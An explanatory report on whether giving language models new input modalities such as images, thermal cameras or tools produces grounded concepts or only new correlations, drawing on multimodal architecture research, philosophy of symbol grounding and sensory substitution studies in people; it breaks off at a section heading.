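# Do New Input Modalities Give AI Systems Grounded Concepts or Only New Correlations?

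## What a new input is and what it might add

Large language models learn from text, but developers have also given them other kinds of input, starting with images and later adding sound, video, thermal pictures, motion sensors, and tools that fetch a measurement on request. Researchers call each kind of input a modality. A model with a new modality can answer questions it could not answer before, but it is often unclear whether the model has come to represent the things the new signals are about, such as the heat of a stove, or has learned only which signals go with which words.

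### How a language model handles text

A language model works on numbers, so software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers. Each layer of the network adjusts every vector using the vectors around it, and the network then computes a probability for every possible next token. During training, a program compares that prediction with the token that came next and adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the right token slightly more probable. It repeats this over trillions of tokens.

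The word "hot" appears near "stove", "burn" and "oven glove", and a network must learn much of how those words are related to predict text well, even though nobody tells it what heat is. A text-trained model therefore already has many learned relations between words that a new sensor's input could be connected to.

### An encoder and a connector on a finished model

The usual way to add a modality is to put two parts in front of a finished language model. An encoder is a network that turns raw input of one modality into vectors. For an image, it typically cuts the picture into a grid of patches and outputs one vector per patch. A connector is a small trained layer that maps the encoder's vectors into the space the language model reads, so that a patch arrives in the same form as a word. In the notation of Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, slightly simplified, the whole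 arrangement is

answer = LM( connector(encoder(image)), vectors of the question )

where LM is the language model. It receives one sequence, picture vectors and then word vectors, and predicts the next token as it always did. A model that takes images and text and answers in text is a vision-language model, or VLM.

The connection between an image encoder and a language model can be very simple. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built the open model LLaVA by linking an existing encoder to an existing language model with a single matrix, which converts image vectors into word-like vectors. They first kept both existing models fixed and trained only the matrix, so that the model would produce the captions of 595,000 images. They then trained the language model too, on 158,000 examples of conversation and reasoning about images. Text-only versions of OpenAI's models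 wrote those examples from captions and lists of object positions, without access to the images, so part of what LLaVA learned to say about images came from text alone.

Some visual detail may also be lost in the connector. Li and colleagues compared each image's nearest neighbours, the images with the most similar vectors, before and after that step. In the open models LLaVA and Idefics2, roughly half of the neighbours changed, and both models became worse at finding pictures of the same bird species. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, nearly 90% changed, yet the share of bird searches with a correct match among the top five results rose from about 12% to 26%. A connector can evidently rearrange what an encoder supplies without making it less useful.

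### Contrastive training on pairs

LLaVA's image encoder came from CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained on 400 million images with their accompanying text. Their method, contrastive training, uses one encoder for images and another for text. Given a batch of N image-text pairs, the encoders learn to predict which of the N × N possible combinations are real. Training pulls the vectors of the real pairs together and pushes those of the other N² − N combinations apart.

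The method works for any two signals that occur together. Girdhar, El-Nouby and colleagues (2023), in *ImageBind*, applied it to thermal pictures and ordinary photographs of the same scenes. For a photograph with vector q and its thermal partner with vector k, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is

L = −log [ exp(q·k/τ) / Σ exp(q·k′/τ) ]

The sum runs over every thermal picture k′ in the batch, the product q·k measures how nearly two vectors point the same way, and τ sets how sharply the loss separates similar pairs from dissimilar ones. Training never paired thermal pictures with text, but the two became comparable because the photographs already shared a space with text. On a two-class test of recognising people in thermal pictures, ImageBind chose the right description 63.4% of the time, a modest improvement on the 50% expected from guessing.

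*What to align in multimodal contrastive learning?* (Dufumier, Castillo Navarro and colleagues, 2024) divides the information that two inputs carry about a task into three kinds, which can help describe what an encoder trained in this way retains. Redundant information is available from either input, unique information from only one, and synergistic information only from both together. For example, a photograph and a thermal picture of the same kitchen might both show that someone is standing at the counter, which is redundant information. Only the thermal picture shows that a switched-off hob is still hot, which is unique information. Whether the red mug is the hot one is synergistic information, because the photograph shows the colour and the thermal picture shows the heat.

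Standard contrastive training rewards an encoder only for keeping the redundant information, which both inputs share. Choi and Kwak (2026) prove a version of this in *Toward Structural Multimodal Representations* for inputs that split cleanly into a shared factor and independent private ones. The mutual information between the inputs then equals the entropy (roughly, the amount of variation) of the shared factor alone, so an optimal contrastive encoder need not keep the private factors. Real signals do not split so cleanly, and an encoder may keep more than its training requires. Still, the result matters for thermal cameras, because the main reason to use one is to detect heat that leaves no trace in a photograph, and training an encoder to match thermal images with photographs does not reward it for preserving that information.

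### Joint training from the start

Developers can also mix images and text from the first training step. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) describes a model with no vision encoder, in which a single layer turns image patches into vectors and one network learns from patches and words together. Engineers call this early fusion and call adding vision to a finished language model late fusion, but definitions vary. An, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling*, reserve "early" for designs without separate encoders. Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, use it for any training that includes images from the start, and their own early-fusion models have a pretrained encoder. According to An and colleagues, encoders that project into the language model's space are still the dominant design for image understanding.

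A model seems to use a new input less the later in training it is introduced. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), from Meta and Oxford, compares models that first trained on between 0 and 800 billion tokens of pure text and then all had the same further training on text and images. The longer the text-only phase, the weaker the activity in the part of the network reserved for images, and the less the text tokens attended to image patches. The paper calls this "vision laziness" and attributes it to mature language models falling back on language priors, the answers they would give from the words alone. Reduced attention is only indirect evidence for that explanation. In a companion experiment, models that started on images later also scored worse on most visual tests, but the total training budget was fixed, so the latest starters saw about 100 billion image tokens and the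 earliest about 500 billion.

Liew and colleagues held the amount of each kind of data constant and found that late fusion predicted image captions better than early fusion but ordinary text worse. The caption advantage shrank as models grew, roughly with the square root of model size, while the disadvantage on text did not change. Better caption prediction also did not lead to better scores on visual tests. Early fusion therefore looks increasingly attractive for large models, although the largest model in this study had only 3.5 billion parameters.

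### A tool that returns a reading

A tool needs no new encoder. The model writes a request, a program carries it out, and the result comes back as text or as an image that the model can already read. Trott's *Vision-language models (VLMs), explained (pt. 2)* describes a 2022 system from Google that connected a language model to a physics simulator and answered questions about physical situations better than the language model did by itself. A thermal camera used as a tool could return the line "surface temperature 212 °C", and the model could then use what it had learned from text about degrees Celsius. But the model would get only what the tool's designer chose to report, and it is harder to say whether it would gain a sense of heat this way than if the camera fed it directly.

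### An invented example: the thermal camera

Suppose a team attaches a thermal camera to a VLM through a new encoder and connector. The camera outputs greyscale pictures in which warmer surfaces look brighter. The team trains the model on captioned pictures of kitchens, and the model then answers "hot" or "not hot" correctly 95% of the time on new kitchen pictures. This example, including the 95% figure, is invented.

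The model could have reached that score by linking bright patches to the word "hot". Or it could have used the thermal image to update an internal state for temperature, which it also uses when it reads the word "hot", sees heated metal glowing orange in a photograph or judges that someone might get burned. Other evidence would then affect that state too. If the user mentions that the stove has been off since yesterday, the model's temperature estimate should fall, and a faintly bright patch should no longer produce the same answer.

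A representation is an internal state that carries information about something and that the system uses because it carries that information. In this report, a *grounded concept* is an internal state that tracks a condition in the world, changes with any input bearing on that condition, and guides answers and actions beyond the pairings seen in training. A *mere correlation* is a learned link from input patterns to outputs that holds only where the training pairings hold. Philosophers have stricter accounts of grounding, and engineers often have a looser one. For example, *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models* (2021), an early use of the encoder recipe, describes merely attaching vision to a language model as "grounding" it.

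The two are harder to tell apart than they may seem. Once the bright-patch link has produced the word "hot", the model can use what it learned from text to fill in the rest, including a sensible warning about burns. A correct warning is therefore weak evidence that the model has anything more than that link. Better evidence would be a correct answer to a question that the word "hot" alone doesn't settle, such as whether a pan is merely uncomfortable to touch or hot enough to set oil alight.

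### Why the contrast needs care

All learning from data starts with correlations. A child, for example, learns "hot" by hearing the word while pulling a hand away from a radiator. We should therefore judge a model by which correlations it learned, whether they pass through an internal state that other inputs and tasks share, and how widely they hold, rather than object that it learned from correlations at all.

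What a model learns from a new input depends on what its training rewards. Trott discusses a test in which VLMs had to choose between captions such as "a mug on a table" and "a mug under a table". The best of these small, early models was right 47.8% of the time, against 25% for guessing and 100% for people, while on a similar task about colour the models made no mistakes. The researchers suggested that captions rarely contain prepositions, and that a contrastive batch hardly ever contains two captions that differ only in one. A model can match nearly every pair by detecting the mug and the table, without using the mug's position.

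Whether a state is shared can differ from one concept to the next inside a single model. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* trained models both to answer questions about simple computer-drawn scenes and to draw such scenes, and removed one concept at a time from one of the two tasks. A model that had met "yellow" only in questions could not draw yellow things, and other colours and shapes failed in the same way. Size, number and spatial relations carried over partly from answering to drawing, but hardly from drawing to answering. Yet models that had practised drawing a colour or shape later learned to answer questions about it faster than models that had never met it, so sharing seems to be a matter of degree. The test used only about a hundred items per concept, and it concerned two visual skills rather than a sensor and a vocabulary. Even so, it gives a reason not to rank concepts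 as easy or hard, since colour failed to carry over here but was the easy case in the mug test.

A test on familiar inputs cannot measure how far a link holds. Radford and colleagues found CLIP "much more robust" than conventionally trained image classifiers with the same accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, so the difference appeared only on other tests. Trott reports a clearer case from 2025. Leading VLMs could state how many rows an ordinary chessboard has, or how many legs an animal has, but when researchers altered the number in the picture, the models averaged about 17.5% accuracy and usually gave the normal number. With unaltered pictures, nobody could have told whether the models were counting or remembering. Newer models may well do better on the altered ones.

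A thermal camera could also hide the difference between a model that links bright patches to the word "hot" and one that represents temperature. Many thermal cameras rescale their brightness to each scene, so in a cold store a lukewarm pipe may be the brightest thing in view. The first model would call the pipe hot. The second might do better, but only if its encoder and connector can recover temperature from the rescaled image. Otherwise it would make the same mistake for a different reason. A single failure or success therefore can't settle which kind of model it is.

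The checks below start with people, because psychologists have long had to work out whether someone wearing a new sensing device perceives with it or merely decodes its signals. For models, the first check is whether the answers depend on the new input. The next ones are how much weight that input gets against other evidence, whether it changes what the model has learned from text, and which internal states carry the information and affect the answers. After that come unfamiliar sensors and tools, and then what the results let us predict about conditions that were absent from training.

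## What would make a model's concept grounded

A test for grounded concepts needs a criterion, and philosophers and cognitive scientists have proposed several that lead to different conclusions about the thermal camera. By some criteria, the camera could give a text-trained model its first contact with heat. By others, the model's word "hot" already referred to heat before anyone attached the camera, and by one, no camera would be enough to ground the concept.

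### The dictionary and the octopus

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed the symbol grounding problem. The words in a computer mean something to the people who read them, and Harnad wanted to know how they could mean anything to the computer itself. The philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, retell his illustration. A learner who knows no language gets a Chinese dictionary written entirely in Chinese. The learner can look up a string of shapes and find more shapes, and can look those up in turn, but never gets from a shape to a thing. Applied to language models, the argument is:

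1. A word means something to a system only if something other than an outside interpreter connects it to what it stands for.
2. Text connects words only to other words.
3. So words mean nothing to a system that has only text.

The argument is valid, so critics have to reject a premise. Premise 2 is plausible for a dictionary, but less obvious for trillions of words written by people who were looking at things, handling them and arguing about them. People write "smoke" near "fire" because fires smoke. Much of the later dispute is about whether such traces count as a connection.

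Language models compute with vectors rather than symbols. Words with similar uses get similar vectors, so the vectors are not arbitrary in the way printed words are, but they are still numbers related to other numbers. Coelho Mollo and Millière call the difficulty of connecting them to things in the world the vector grounding problem. It also applies to pictures, which reach the model as vectors too.

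In 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the worry with a thought experiment. Two English speakers on neighbouring islands send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns of the messages. It then cuts the cable and answers each islander in the other's place, although it has never encountered objects they mention, such as coconuts, and does not know that the signals are about anything.

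Bender and Koller predicted that the octopus would eventually fail, for example when an islander asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often answer such questions plausibly. The prediction has therefore held up poorly. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's own version, the islanders may never notice the switch. This makes the story harder to refute and harder to test, because it no longer predicts that the octopus will fail and relies only on the intuition that its messages mean nothing to it.

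### Five relations called grounding

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "grounding", which researchers use for several different relations. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five. Referential grounding connects a representation to the thing it is about, as "Paris" connects to the city. Sensorimotor grounding connects it to the system's own sensory and motor states, as "football" connects to the look of a pitch and the movement of a kick. Relational grounding connects words to other words, such as "bachelor" to "unmarried". Communicative grounding is how two speakers make sure they mean the same thing. Epistemic grounding connects words to stored information, as when a medical program looks up symptoms in its database.

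Engineers can correctly call every vision-language model grounded in the sensorimotor sense, because a connector is designed to link words to picture vectors. A tool that fetches temperature readings arguably adds epistemic grounding. But Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding solves Harnad's problem. The other four kinds of grounding connect one representation to another, or assume that speakers and databases already have meaningful representations, so they don't explain how any representation came to be about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow an exception for logical words such as "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences they permit.

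### Information and selection

The final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) gives two conditions for referential grounding, both taken from theories of representation in animals. A state must carry information about something in the world, and it must have a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying that information.

Carrying information is not enough, because every effect carries some information about its cause. Smoke carries information about fire, but smoke does not represent anything until some creature uses it to find or avoid fires. A representation must also be capable of being wrong, and this is why the account includes history. Certain neurons in the visual cortex fire when there is an edge in view, and evolution preserved them because they do. When an optical illusion makes them fire without an edge, they fail at what evolution preserved them for,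 and so they misrepresent. Applied to language models, the argument is:

1. A state refers to something if it carries information about that thing, and if evolution, learning or training preserved the state for that reason.
2. Some internal states of language models carry information about the world.
3. Training preserved some of these states because they carry it.
4. So some internal states of language models refer to things in the world.

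Coelho Mollo and Millière defend premise 2 by noting that most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet they can still think about it. Information about uranium reached them through other people's words, and it reaches language models the same way.

Premise 3 depends mostly on what developers do after a model has learned to predict text. They typically ask people which of two answers is better and train the model towards the preferred ones. If people prefer true answers, this training strengthens the internal states that help produce them, and whether an answer is true depends on the world. The model can still make mistakes, which then count as misrepresentations. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that text prediction alone may be enough in narrow domains. For instance, a network that predicts moves in a board game may come to track the position on the board because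 that is an efficient way to predict the next move.

Premise 1 is the most controversial. Commenting on a 2026 Brains Blog post by Coelho Mollo and Millière, Wojciech Kryszak objected that engineers also tune PID controllers, the simple feedback devices that hold an oven at a set temperature, until their internal states guide them to success. Coelho Mollo and Millière may have to accept that such a device represents temperature. This would be less strange than it sounds, since they do not think that having content requires a mind, but it would make referential grounding a modest achievement.

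In their own thought experiment, Swamp LLM, an untrained network is identical to a trained chatbot through an extraordinary coincidence in its random starting weights. It gives the same answers, and any measurement of its internal states gives the same result. Yet on this account none of those states refers to anything, because no selection process shaped them. Inspecting a model therefore cannot establish that it meets the selection condition. Records of its training can help establish this, but they cannot show whether history matters to meaning.

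The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that it would be odd for a minor finishing step in training to determine whether a model has content, because that step is not what makes language models impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that content and impressiveness are separate matters. This is fair, but it means we learn little about how well a model will perform from the fact that its states refer to the world. In their 2026 post, they also say that a good theory of content should help predict what happens when researchers intervene on a network's states. Swamp LLM would respond to every intervention exactly as its trained twin does, so the predictions must come from the information the states carry and how the network uses it. A model's history helps indirectly, since what training rewarded is a good clue to what the states track.

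### What a camera or a body adds

Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that neither extra modalities nor a body is necessary or sufficient for reference. The argument above about models that learn only from text is meant to show that they are not necessary. To show that they are not sufficient, the 2023 version of the paper describes an imaginary implant, the Sensorigraph, that records everything a person senses and does from birth. Scientists fit it to millions of people and train a network to predict the next few seconds of a recording from the preceding ones. The network's word "football" would then be linked to sights, sounds and kicks, so its sensorimotor grounding would be about as good as possible. But it would still learn from records of other people's contact with the world, as a language model does, and nothing guarantees that training would give its states the function of tracking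 the world. The recordings would carry far more information about the world than text does, but Coelho Mollo and Millière regard this as a difference of degree.

They apply the same reasoning to CLIP, which learned to match photographs with captions, and doubt that this training selected for tracking anything beyond what the matching required. Their standards seem inconsistent, because if predicting moves can select for tracking a board, then matching captions could select for tracking dogs. A model might also achieve reference for some concepts but not others. The mug test, for example, suggests that matching captions selects more strongly for tracking mugs than for tracking where they are.

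LLaVA's second training stage changed the language model's weights and rewarded answers that matched pictures. The argument that the connector in such models gives the language model no new reference depends on those weights staying frozen, so it does not cover LLaVA.

The selection condition also gives no clear answer for the invented thermal camera. Suppose the hot surfaces were the bright ones in every training picture. Training then preserved a state that carried information about both heat and brightness, and it is not obvious from that history which one the state is about. Coelho Mollo and Millière dismiss general worries about whether content is determinate as misguided in a scientific theory. But anyone relying on the camera would need to know which one the state follows, and only cases like the cold store can show that.

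Whether a body helps ground a model's words depends on whether the model is trained on the results of the body's actions. In SayCan, a robot system from 2022, a language model splits an instruction such as "bring me an apple" into steps, and separate software moves the robot. The language model wasn't trained on whether the robot found the apple, so connecting it to the robot doesn't change what its words refer to. In a 2020 experiment, an agent in a virtual room learned the name of an unfamiliar object ("This is a dax") and earned a reward for picking up the right one. Coelho Mollo and Millière have little doubt that the agent's words referred to objects in that virtual world.

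In 2026 they added that vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take images and an instruction and output robot movements, are closer to that second case. Their examples are Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series, which are trained on images and language together with the robot's bodily states and recorded actions. At least some internal states then persist because they help the robot achieve a result. This argument is weaker for a model that only copies recorded movements, since its training rewards resemblance to the recording even if the robot fails to grasp the cup.

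When a model uses tools, it is also unclear which part of the system has the content. Coelho Mollo and Millière list the language model, a planning module, the temporary state of the whole system, and the loop of tool calls over time as candidates, and suggest that different parts may acquire content through different histories. For example, the line "surface temperature 212 °C" might be about a stove because of how engineers built and calibrated the thermal camera, but that would not settle whether the language model's own state is also about the stove. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that a model's states may have content that does not match any human concept, so a researcher who looks only for "hot" could miss what a state tracks.

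### Direct contact with things

Harnad (2023), in *Vector Grounding?*, replied that Coelho Mollo and Millière had missed his point, although he had only skimmed their paper and commented mainly on its abstract. He agrees that most words get their meaning through other words, which he calls indirect grounding, but says this works only for someone who has already grounded enough words directly, by being able to recognise and manipulate the things they name. He and his colleagues found that about 1,000 such words would be enough to define all the others in a dictionary. On this view, people can learn about uranium from a book because they already know other things at first hand, whereas a model that has only text does not.

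Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument against sensorimotor grounding does not fully answer Harnad. It works against the idea that a word is grounded by a link to an inner sensory image, but Harnad means an ability to pick out actual apples and do things with them. According to Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, the final version of Coelho Mollo and Millière's paper also covers direct contact between sensors and the world, and denies that reference requires it. The main disagreement is therefore over whether a word refers because of what a system can do or because of how its states came about.

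Harnad's criterion is easier to test, because one can show a system an unfamiliar apple and see what it does. But the dictionary result shows only how few words need support from something outside language, not what kind of support. Harnad also says it is unclear how many senses, or what kind of body, would be enough. He has in mind an autonomous robot that people could not tell from a human over a lifetime, and a VLM with a thermal camera falls far short of that. An undated post on his blog, *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, says that language models rely on knowledge people have already grounded and written down, and calls this cheating on the Turing test.

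The philosophy student Florin Cojocariu challenges the selection condition in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (2023; the journal issue came out in 2026). Cojocariu argues that the theory became credible through cases involving animals such as frogs. A frog whose fly detector misfires goes hungry, so the same world that the detector represents also selects it. A language model's training selects for text that human raters approve of. Only the raters have experienced things like touching a hot stove, so the model's connection to the world comes from them.

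Cojocariu also distinguishes causal ancestry from causal coupling. The frog's detector stops firing when the fly leaves, but a language model's weights don't change when a fire goes out. He imagines settlers who take a language model to Mars. For them, "outside" soon means a lethal vacuum, but the model keeps suggesting that they step outside for fresh air until someone trains it on Martian text.

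The example shows a real weakness of text-only models with fixed weights, although mentioning Mars in the prompt might be enough to change the advice. It is less effective against a model with a sensor. When a stove cools, a thermal encoder's output changes, which is the coupling Cojocariu says text-trained models lack. He still denies that adding a camera would ground the model, because he also requires a history of successive encounters, from a particular place in the world, in which something matters to the organism. Training on large batches of data provides no such history. His argument about the camera depends entirely on this extra requirement, which he supports largely with an account of how children learn words. Even if children must meet dogs before they can refer to them, it doesn't follow that every system must.

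### Relations and inherited words

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that meaning lies in the relations among a system's internal states, which makes contact with things matter much less. If the meaning of "hot" is a role in thought made up of relations to states for "cold", "burn" and "glow", and training on text can reproduce those relations, then a text-only model can have the concept. This account works well for logical words, and fairly well for colours, since being closer to orange than to green is part of what red is. The usual objection is that the same pattern of relations could fit many different subject matters, so something else must tie it to ours. On Piantadosi and Hill's view, a new modality changes a concept only if it changes the concept's relations to others.

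Models may also inherit reference from the people whose words they learned. Rhee attributes versions of this view to Mandelkern and Linzen and to Koch. People can talk about Napoleon without having met him because they got the name, through others, from people who had. If a model's use of "hot" likewise descends from human use, the model refers to heat whether or not it has a camera. Rhee accepts much of this but notes that it doesn't explain how a model selects among a word's many associations in a given context. Inherited reference is therefore a poor guide to whether a model can tell a hot pan from a cold one.

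### Thought without senses

Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, examines a broader argument: language models have no senses, genuine thought requires senses, and so language models do not think. He rejects the second premise. To be fair to its defenders, he counts as sensing anything that involves input from the environment, sensory experience or picture-like representation, and then describes a "pure thinker" that has never had any of these. His argument is:

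1. A pure thinker is conceivable, for example an AI that thinks only about arithmetic.
2. Whatever seems conceivable is possible, unless there is some specific reason to think otherwise.
3. There is no good reason of that kind here.
4. So thought without senses is possible.

The candidates Chalmers considers under premise 3 include the claims that all concepts are partly sensory and that all thought consists partly of relations to the environment. He finds good support only for the weaker claims that some concepts and some thoughts are like this. It could also turn out that all human thinking depends on a hidden process that requires senses. A system without that process would then be doing something else, which Chalmers calls "schminking", but he thinks schminking would be on a par with thinking.

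The weakest step is probably premise 2, because people can seem to conceive of things that turn out to be impossible. Chalmers claims only that a lack of senses does not rule out thought in language models, and he accepts that it limits which thoughts are possible. A concept such as *red* can be partly sensory, but this is much less plausible for *two*. *Hot* seems closer to *red*, so a thermal camera might add something to it that text cannot. But a grey thermal image of a stove is very different from warmth on the skin, and Chalmers's argument does not settle whether the image could stand in for the warmth.

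### Content, consciousness and what experiments can settle

A state has content if it is about something. Coelho Mollo and Millière say explicitly that content does not imply consciousness, understanding or a mind. The edge-detecting neurons, for example, represent edges without knowing anything about them. Havlík (2023), in *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, describes an argument by Anders Søgaard that separates even understanding from consciousness, because people can understand language unconsciously. Cojocariu rejects this separation because he holds that grounding is achieved through experience. He concludes that no test conducted in language can distinguish a grounded system from an ungrounded one that has mastered language well enough.

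If grounding requires experience, the experiments considered here cannot settle whether a model has grounded concepts, with or without a camera. They also cannot settle whether meaning requires a selection history, or whether relations among internal states are enough. Trott, in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)*, describes a related difficulty in research on people. Alternatives to grounding are hard to state clearly, so it is hard to design experiments that would support them, and failing to find evidence of grounding is not evidence against it.

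Experiments can still show whether a model's internal state tracks heat or brightness, whether the model uses that state, and what the model can recognise and do. The working sense of a grounded concept, given in the last row below, requires only what such experiments can show.

| Criterion | What a new modality would do | Observation that would bear on it | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|---|
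| Direct grounding (Harnad) | Help, if the model can then recognise and manipulate what its words name | Success with unfamiliar objects | How many words, senses and actions are enough |
| Information and selection (Coelho Mollo and Millière) | Help, if training preserves states because they carry information about the world | What the states track, and records of what training rewarded | Whether meaning requires a history |
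| Lived encounter (Cojocariu) | Nothing by itself | No test in language; a history of encounters would be relevant | Whether grounding requires experience |
| Relations among internal states (Piantadosi and Hill) | Change a concept, if its relations to other concepts change | Those relations before and after training on the new input | Whether relations fix what a concept is about |
| Inherited reference (Mandelkern and Linzen; Koch) | Nothing for words that already refer | Whether the model's use of a word descends from human use | Whether such descent is enough for reference |
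| Partly sensory concepts (Chalmers) | Perhaps add to *red* or *hot*, but little to *two* | Whether sensory concepts improve more than abstract ones | Whether the concept changed or only the performance |
| Working sense of a grounded concept | Help, if the input updates a state that other inputs and tasks share | Whether new evidence changes related answers and actions, including in unfamiliar conditions | Whether the state refers in a philosopher's sense, and whether the model is conscious |

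## Sensory substitution: perceiving through a device or decoding its signal

Since the late 1960s, psychologists have fitted people with devices that turn one kind of signal into another, to find out whether wearers come to perceive things through the device or only become good at working out what its signals mean. Sensory substitution devices deliver through one sense the information that people usually get through another, for example by turning camera images into patterns on the skin. Sensory augmentation devices deliver a signal that no human sense supplies, such as the direction of magnetic north. Wearers differ from language models in having bodies and other working senses, but both have a large stock of concepts before the new input arrives, so a similar question comes up about what the input adds.

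### Four devices and their codes

In 1969 the neuroscientist Paul Bach-y-Rita and his colleagues described a tactile vision system for blind people. It converted coarse greyscale camera images into vibrations on the wearer's back. *The co-constitution of the self and the world* (Gapenne, 2014) describes a version with a square grid of 400 stimulators. A circle in front of the camera became a circle on the skin, so wearers did not have to learn an unfamiliar code for shape.

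Later devices presented the image on the tongue. *How well do you see what you hear?* (Haigh, Brown and colleagues, 2013) describes a tongue display with 144 electrodes. Software averaged each 280-by-180-pixel camera frame down to a 12-by-12 pattern of weak electrical stimulation.

Peter Meijer's vOICe turns camera images into sound, scanning from left to right once a second. Height in the picture becomes pitch and brightness becomes loudness, so a bright line that climbs towards the right becomes a rising tone. It divides the picture into 11,264 points, far more than the tongue display, and the ear can probably make better use of them than the tongue could. Haigh and colleagues cite estimates that a fingertip can carry about 100 bits of information per second, the ear about 10,000 and the eye about 4.3 million. Any device that replaces sight with touch or hearing therefore discards most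 of what an eye would pass on.

The feelSpace belt is an augmentation device. In *Learning New Sensorimotor Contingencies*, König, Schumann and colleagues (2016) used a version with an electronic compass and 30 vibrating elements around the waist. The belt vibrates on the side that faces north, so when the wearer turns right, the vibration moves round to the left.

### What users could do after practice

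People learn to do simple tasks with sensory substitution devices quickly. Deroy and Auvray (2012), in *Reading the World through the Skin and Ears*, report that most users of tactile devices can walk around and avoid obstacles within an hour or two, and that the tongue display takes about eight hours to use reasonably well. People who train with the vOICe learn to point at objects and to sort new ones into categories such as "plant" or "boot".

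Perceiving fine detail takes longer. Researchers test it as they would test eyesight, by asking which way progressively smaller letter Es are facing. A score of 20/200, the threshold for legal blindness in the United States, means that someone needs to be 20 feet from a chart that a person with normal sight can read from 200 feet. According to Haigh and colleagues, nine blind people with between 55 and 101 hours of training on the vOICe scored between 20/200 and 20/600. Two users of the tongue display reportedly reached 20/430 after nine hours, but Haigh and colleagues calculate that its few electrodes should allow no better than about 20/2160, so the reported score may greatly overstate the users' acuity.

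Even experienced users perceive more slowly, less accurately and with more effort than people using an ordinary sense. Deroy and Auvray add that nobody had shown that users could track or identify several objects at once, which sighted people do easily. There is some early evidence that users can do this to a modest degree. Briscoe (2015), in *Bodily Action and Distal Attribution in Sensory Substitution*, quotes a 1970 report from Bach-y-Rita's group in which blind users, after an hour of practice with a turntable, could say where two or three objects stood on it. But this is much simpler than following the players in a basketball game, and few blind people have adopted the devices.

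### Reports of objects out in the world

A new user of a sensory substitution device notices buzzing on the skin or noise in the ears. After practice, some users say they are aware of objects in front of them instead. Psychologists call this distal attribution. *Sensory Substitution is Substitution* (Martin and Le Corre, 2015) quotes Bach-y-Rita's group, whose subjects said spontaneously that the information "seems to come from in front of the camera".

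Philosophers most often cite the report of Guarniero, a philosophy student who wrote in 1974 that soon after he had learned to scan with the camera, "the sensations no longer felt as if they were on my back". He now perceived objects as having a top and bottom and a left and right side, but no depth, so even he describes something quite unlike normal sight. Deroy and Auvray point out that much of the philosophical discussion has relied on his testimony, although a philosophy student is hardly a naive witness.

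Distal attribution may also need more practice than most experiments allow. *The Unfolding Space Glove* reports that Bach-y-Rita's participants had trained for 20 to 40 hours, and one for 150. People who wore the glove, a newer device that signals the positions of nearby objects on the hand, did not describe anything like distal attribution after two hours, although they closely connected the signals with their own movements and with places around them.

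Blind people who use a cane feel the pavement at its tip rather than in the hand, but they do not see the pavement. This experience, called distal attribution, therefore cannot show that a device has restored sight. Gapenne adds that the term covers two different discoveries: that a signal has a cause other than the wearer's own actions, and that this cause is some distance away.

### Whether users must control the camera

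Bach-y-Rita's group found that when the camera was fixed, people had great difficulty identifying shapes and talked about feelings on their backs. When they could turn the camera themselves, they soon recognised the shapes and talked about objects in front of them. The philosophers Susan Hurley and Alva Noë concluded that active movement is required, because the wearer has to learn in practice how the signals change with movement.

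The finding alone does not establish this. A moving camera supplies more views than a fixed one no matter who moves it, so a fair test would give the same changing pictures to people who do not control the camera. Users in these studies also knew what the device was for, which gave them good reason to expect objects. In 1986 William Epstein and colleagues removed that expectation by giving blindfolded people a head camera that controlled vibrations on one finger, without explaining how the device worked. The participants noticed that their movements affected the vibrations but never arrived at the idea of a distant object.

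Auvray, Hanneton and colleagues (2005), in *There is something out there*, suspected that the questions in that experiment had been too coarse. They divided distal attribution into three parts: noticing that movement and signal are linked, inferring that there is an object, and interpreting changes in the signal as changes of position in space. They blindfolded 60 students, seated them in a dark room with a luminous object, and gave them headphones with a hidden camera that controlled the sound. Some students moved the object by hand or with a lever, while others could only move themselves. A control group of 12 heard recordings from earlier participants, so their own movements had no effect on what they heard.

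After 20 minutes the students rated seven explanations of the sounds from 0 to 10. Those whose movements affected the sounds gave explanations involving a link with movement an average of 5.3 and the others 1.4, while the control group rated the others higher. But the correct explanation, that a camera was filming a luminous object, scored 5.2. The students preferred the idea that sensors were converting the positions of their heads and hands directly into sound, which scored 6.4.

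Next, the students moved a sheet of cardboard up and down in front of their faces, which interrupted the sound whenever it hid the light. The correct explanation's score rose to 7.3, and it became the favourite. Auvray and colleagues suggest that without the cardboard, each movement produces its own sound, as if the wearer were playing an instrument, whereas the cardboard allows the same posture to produce either sound or silence. On their account, the cardboard also shows that there must be a gap between the wearer and the source, since something can come between them.

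The experiment supports part of the active-control claim. People easily discover that they are affecting a signal, but this does not immediately lead them to the idea of an object. However, the ratings measure what the students believed about the apparatus, and the list included the correct explanation, so a student could have deduced that there was a lamp in the room while still hearing only tones.

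### Judging distance with one buzzing motor

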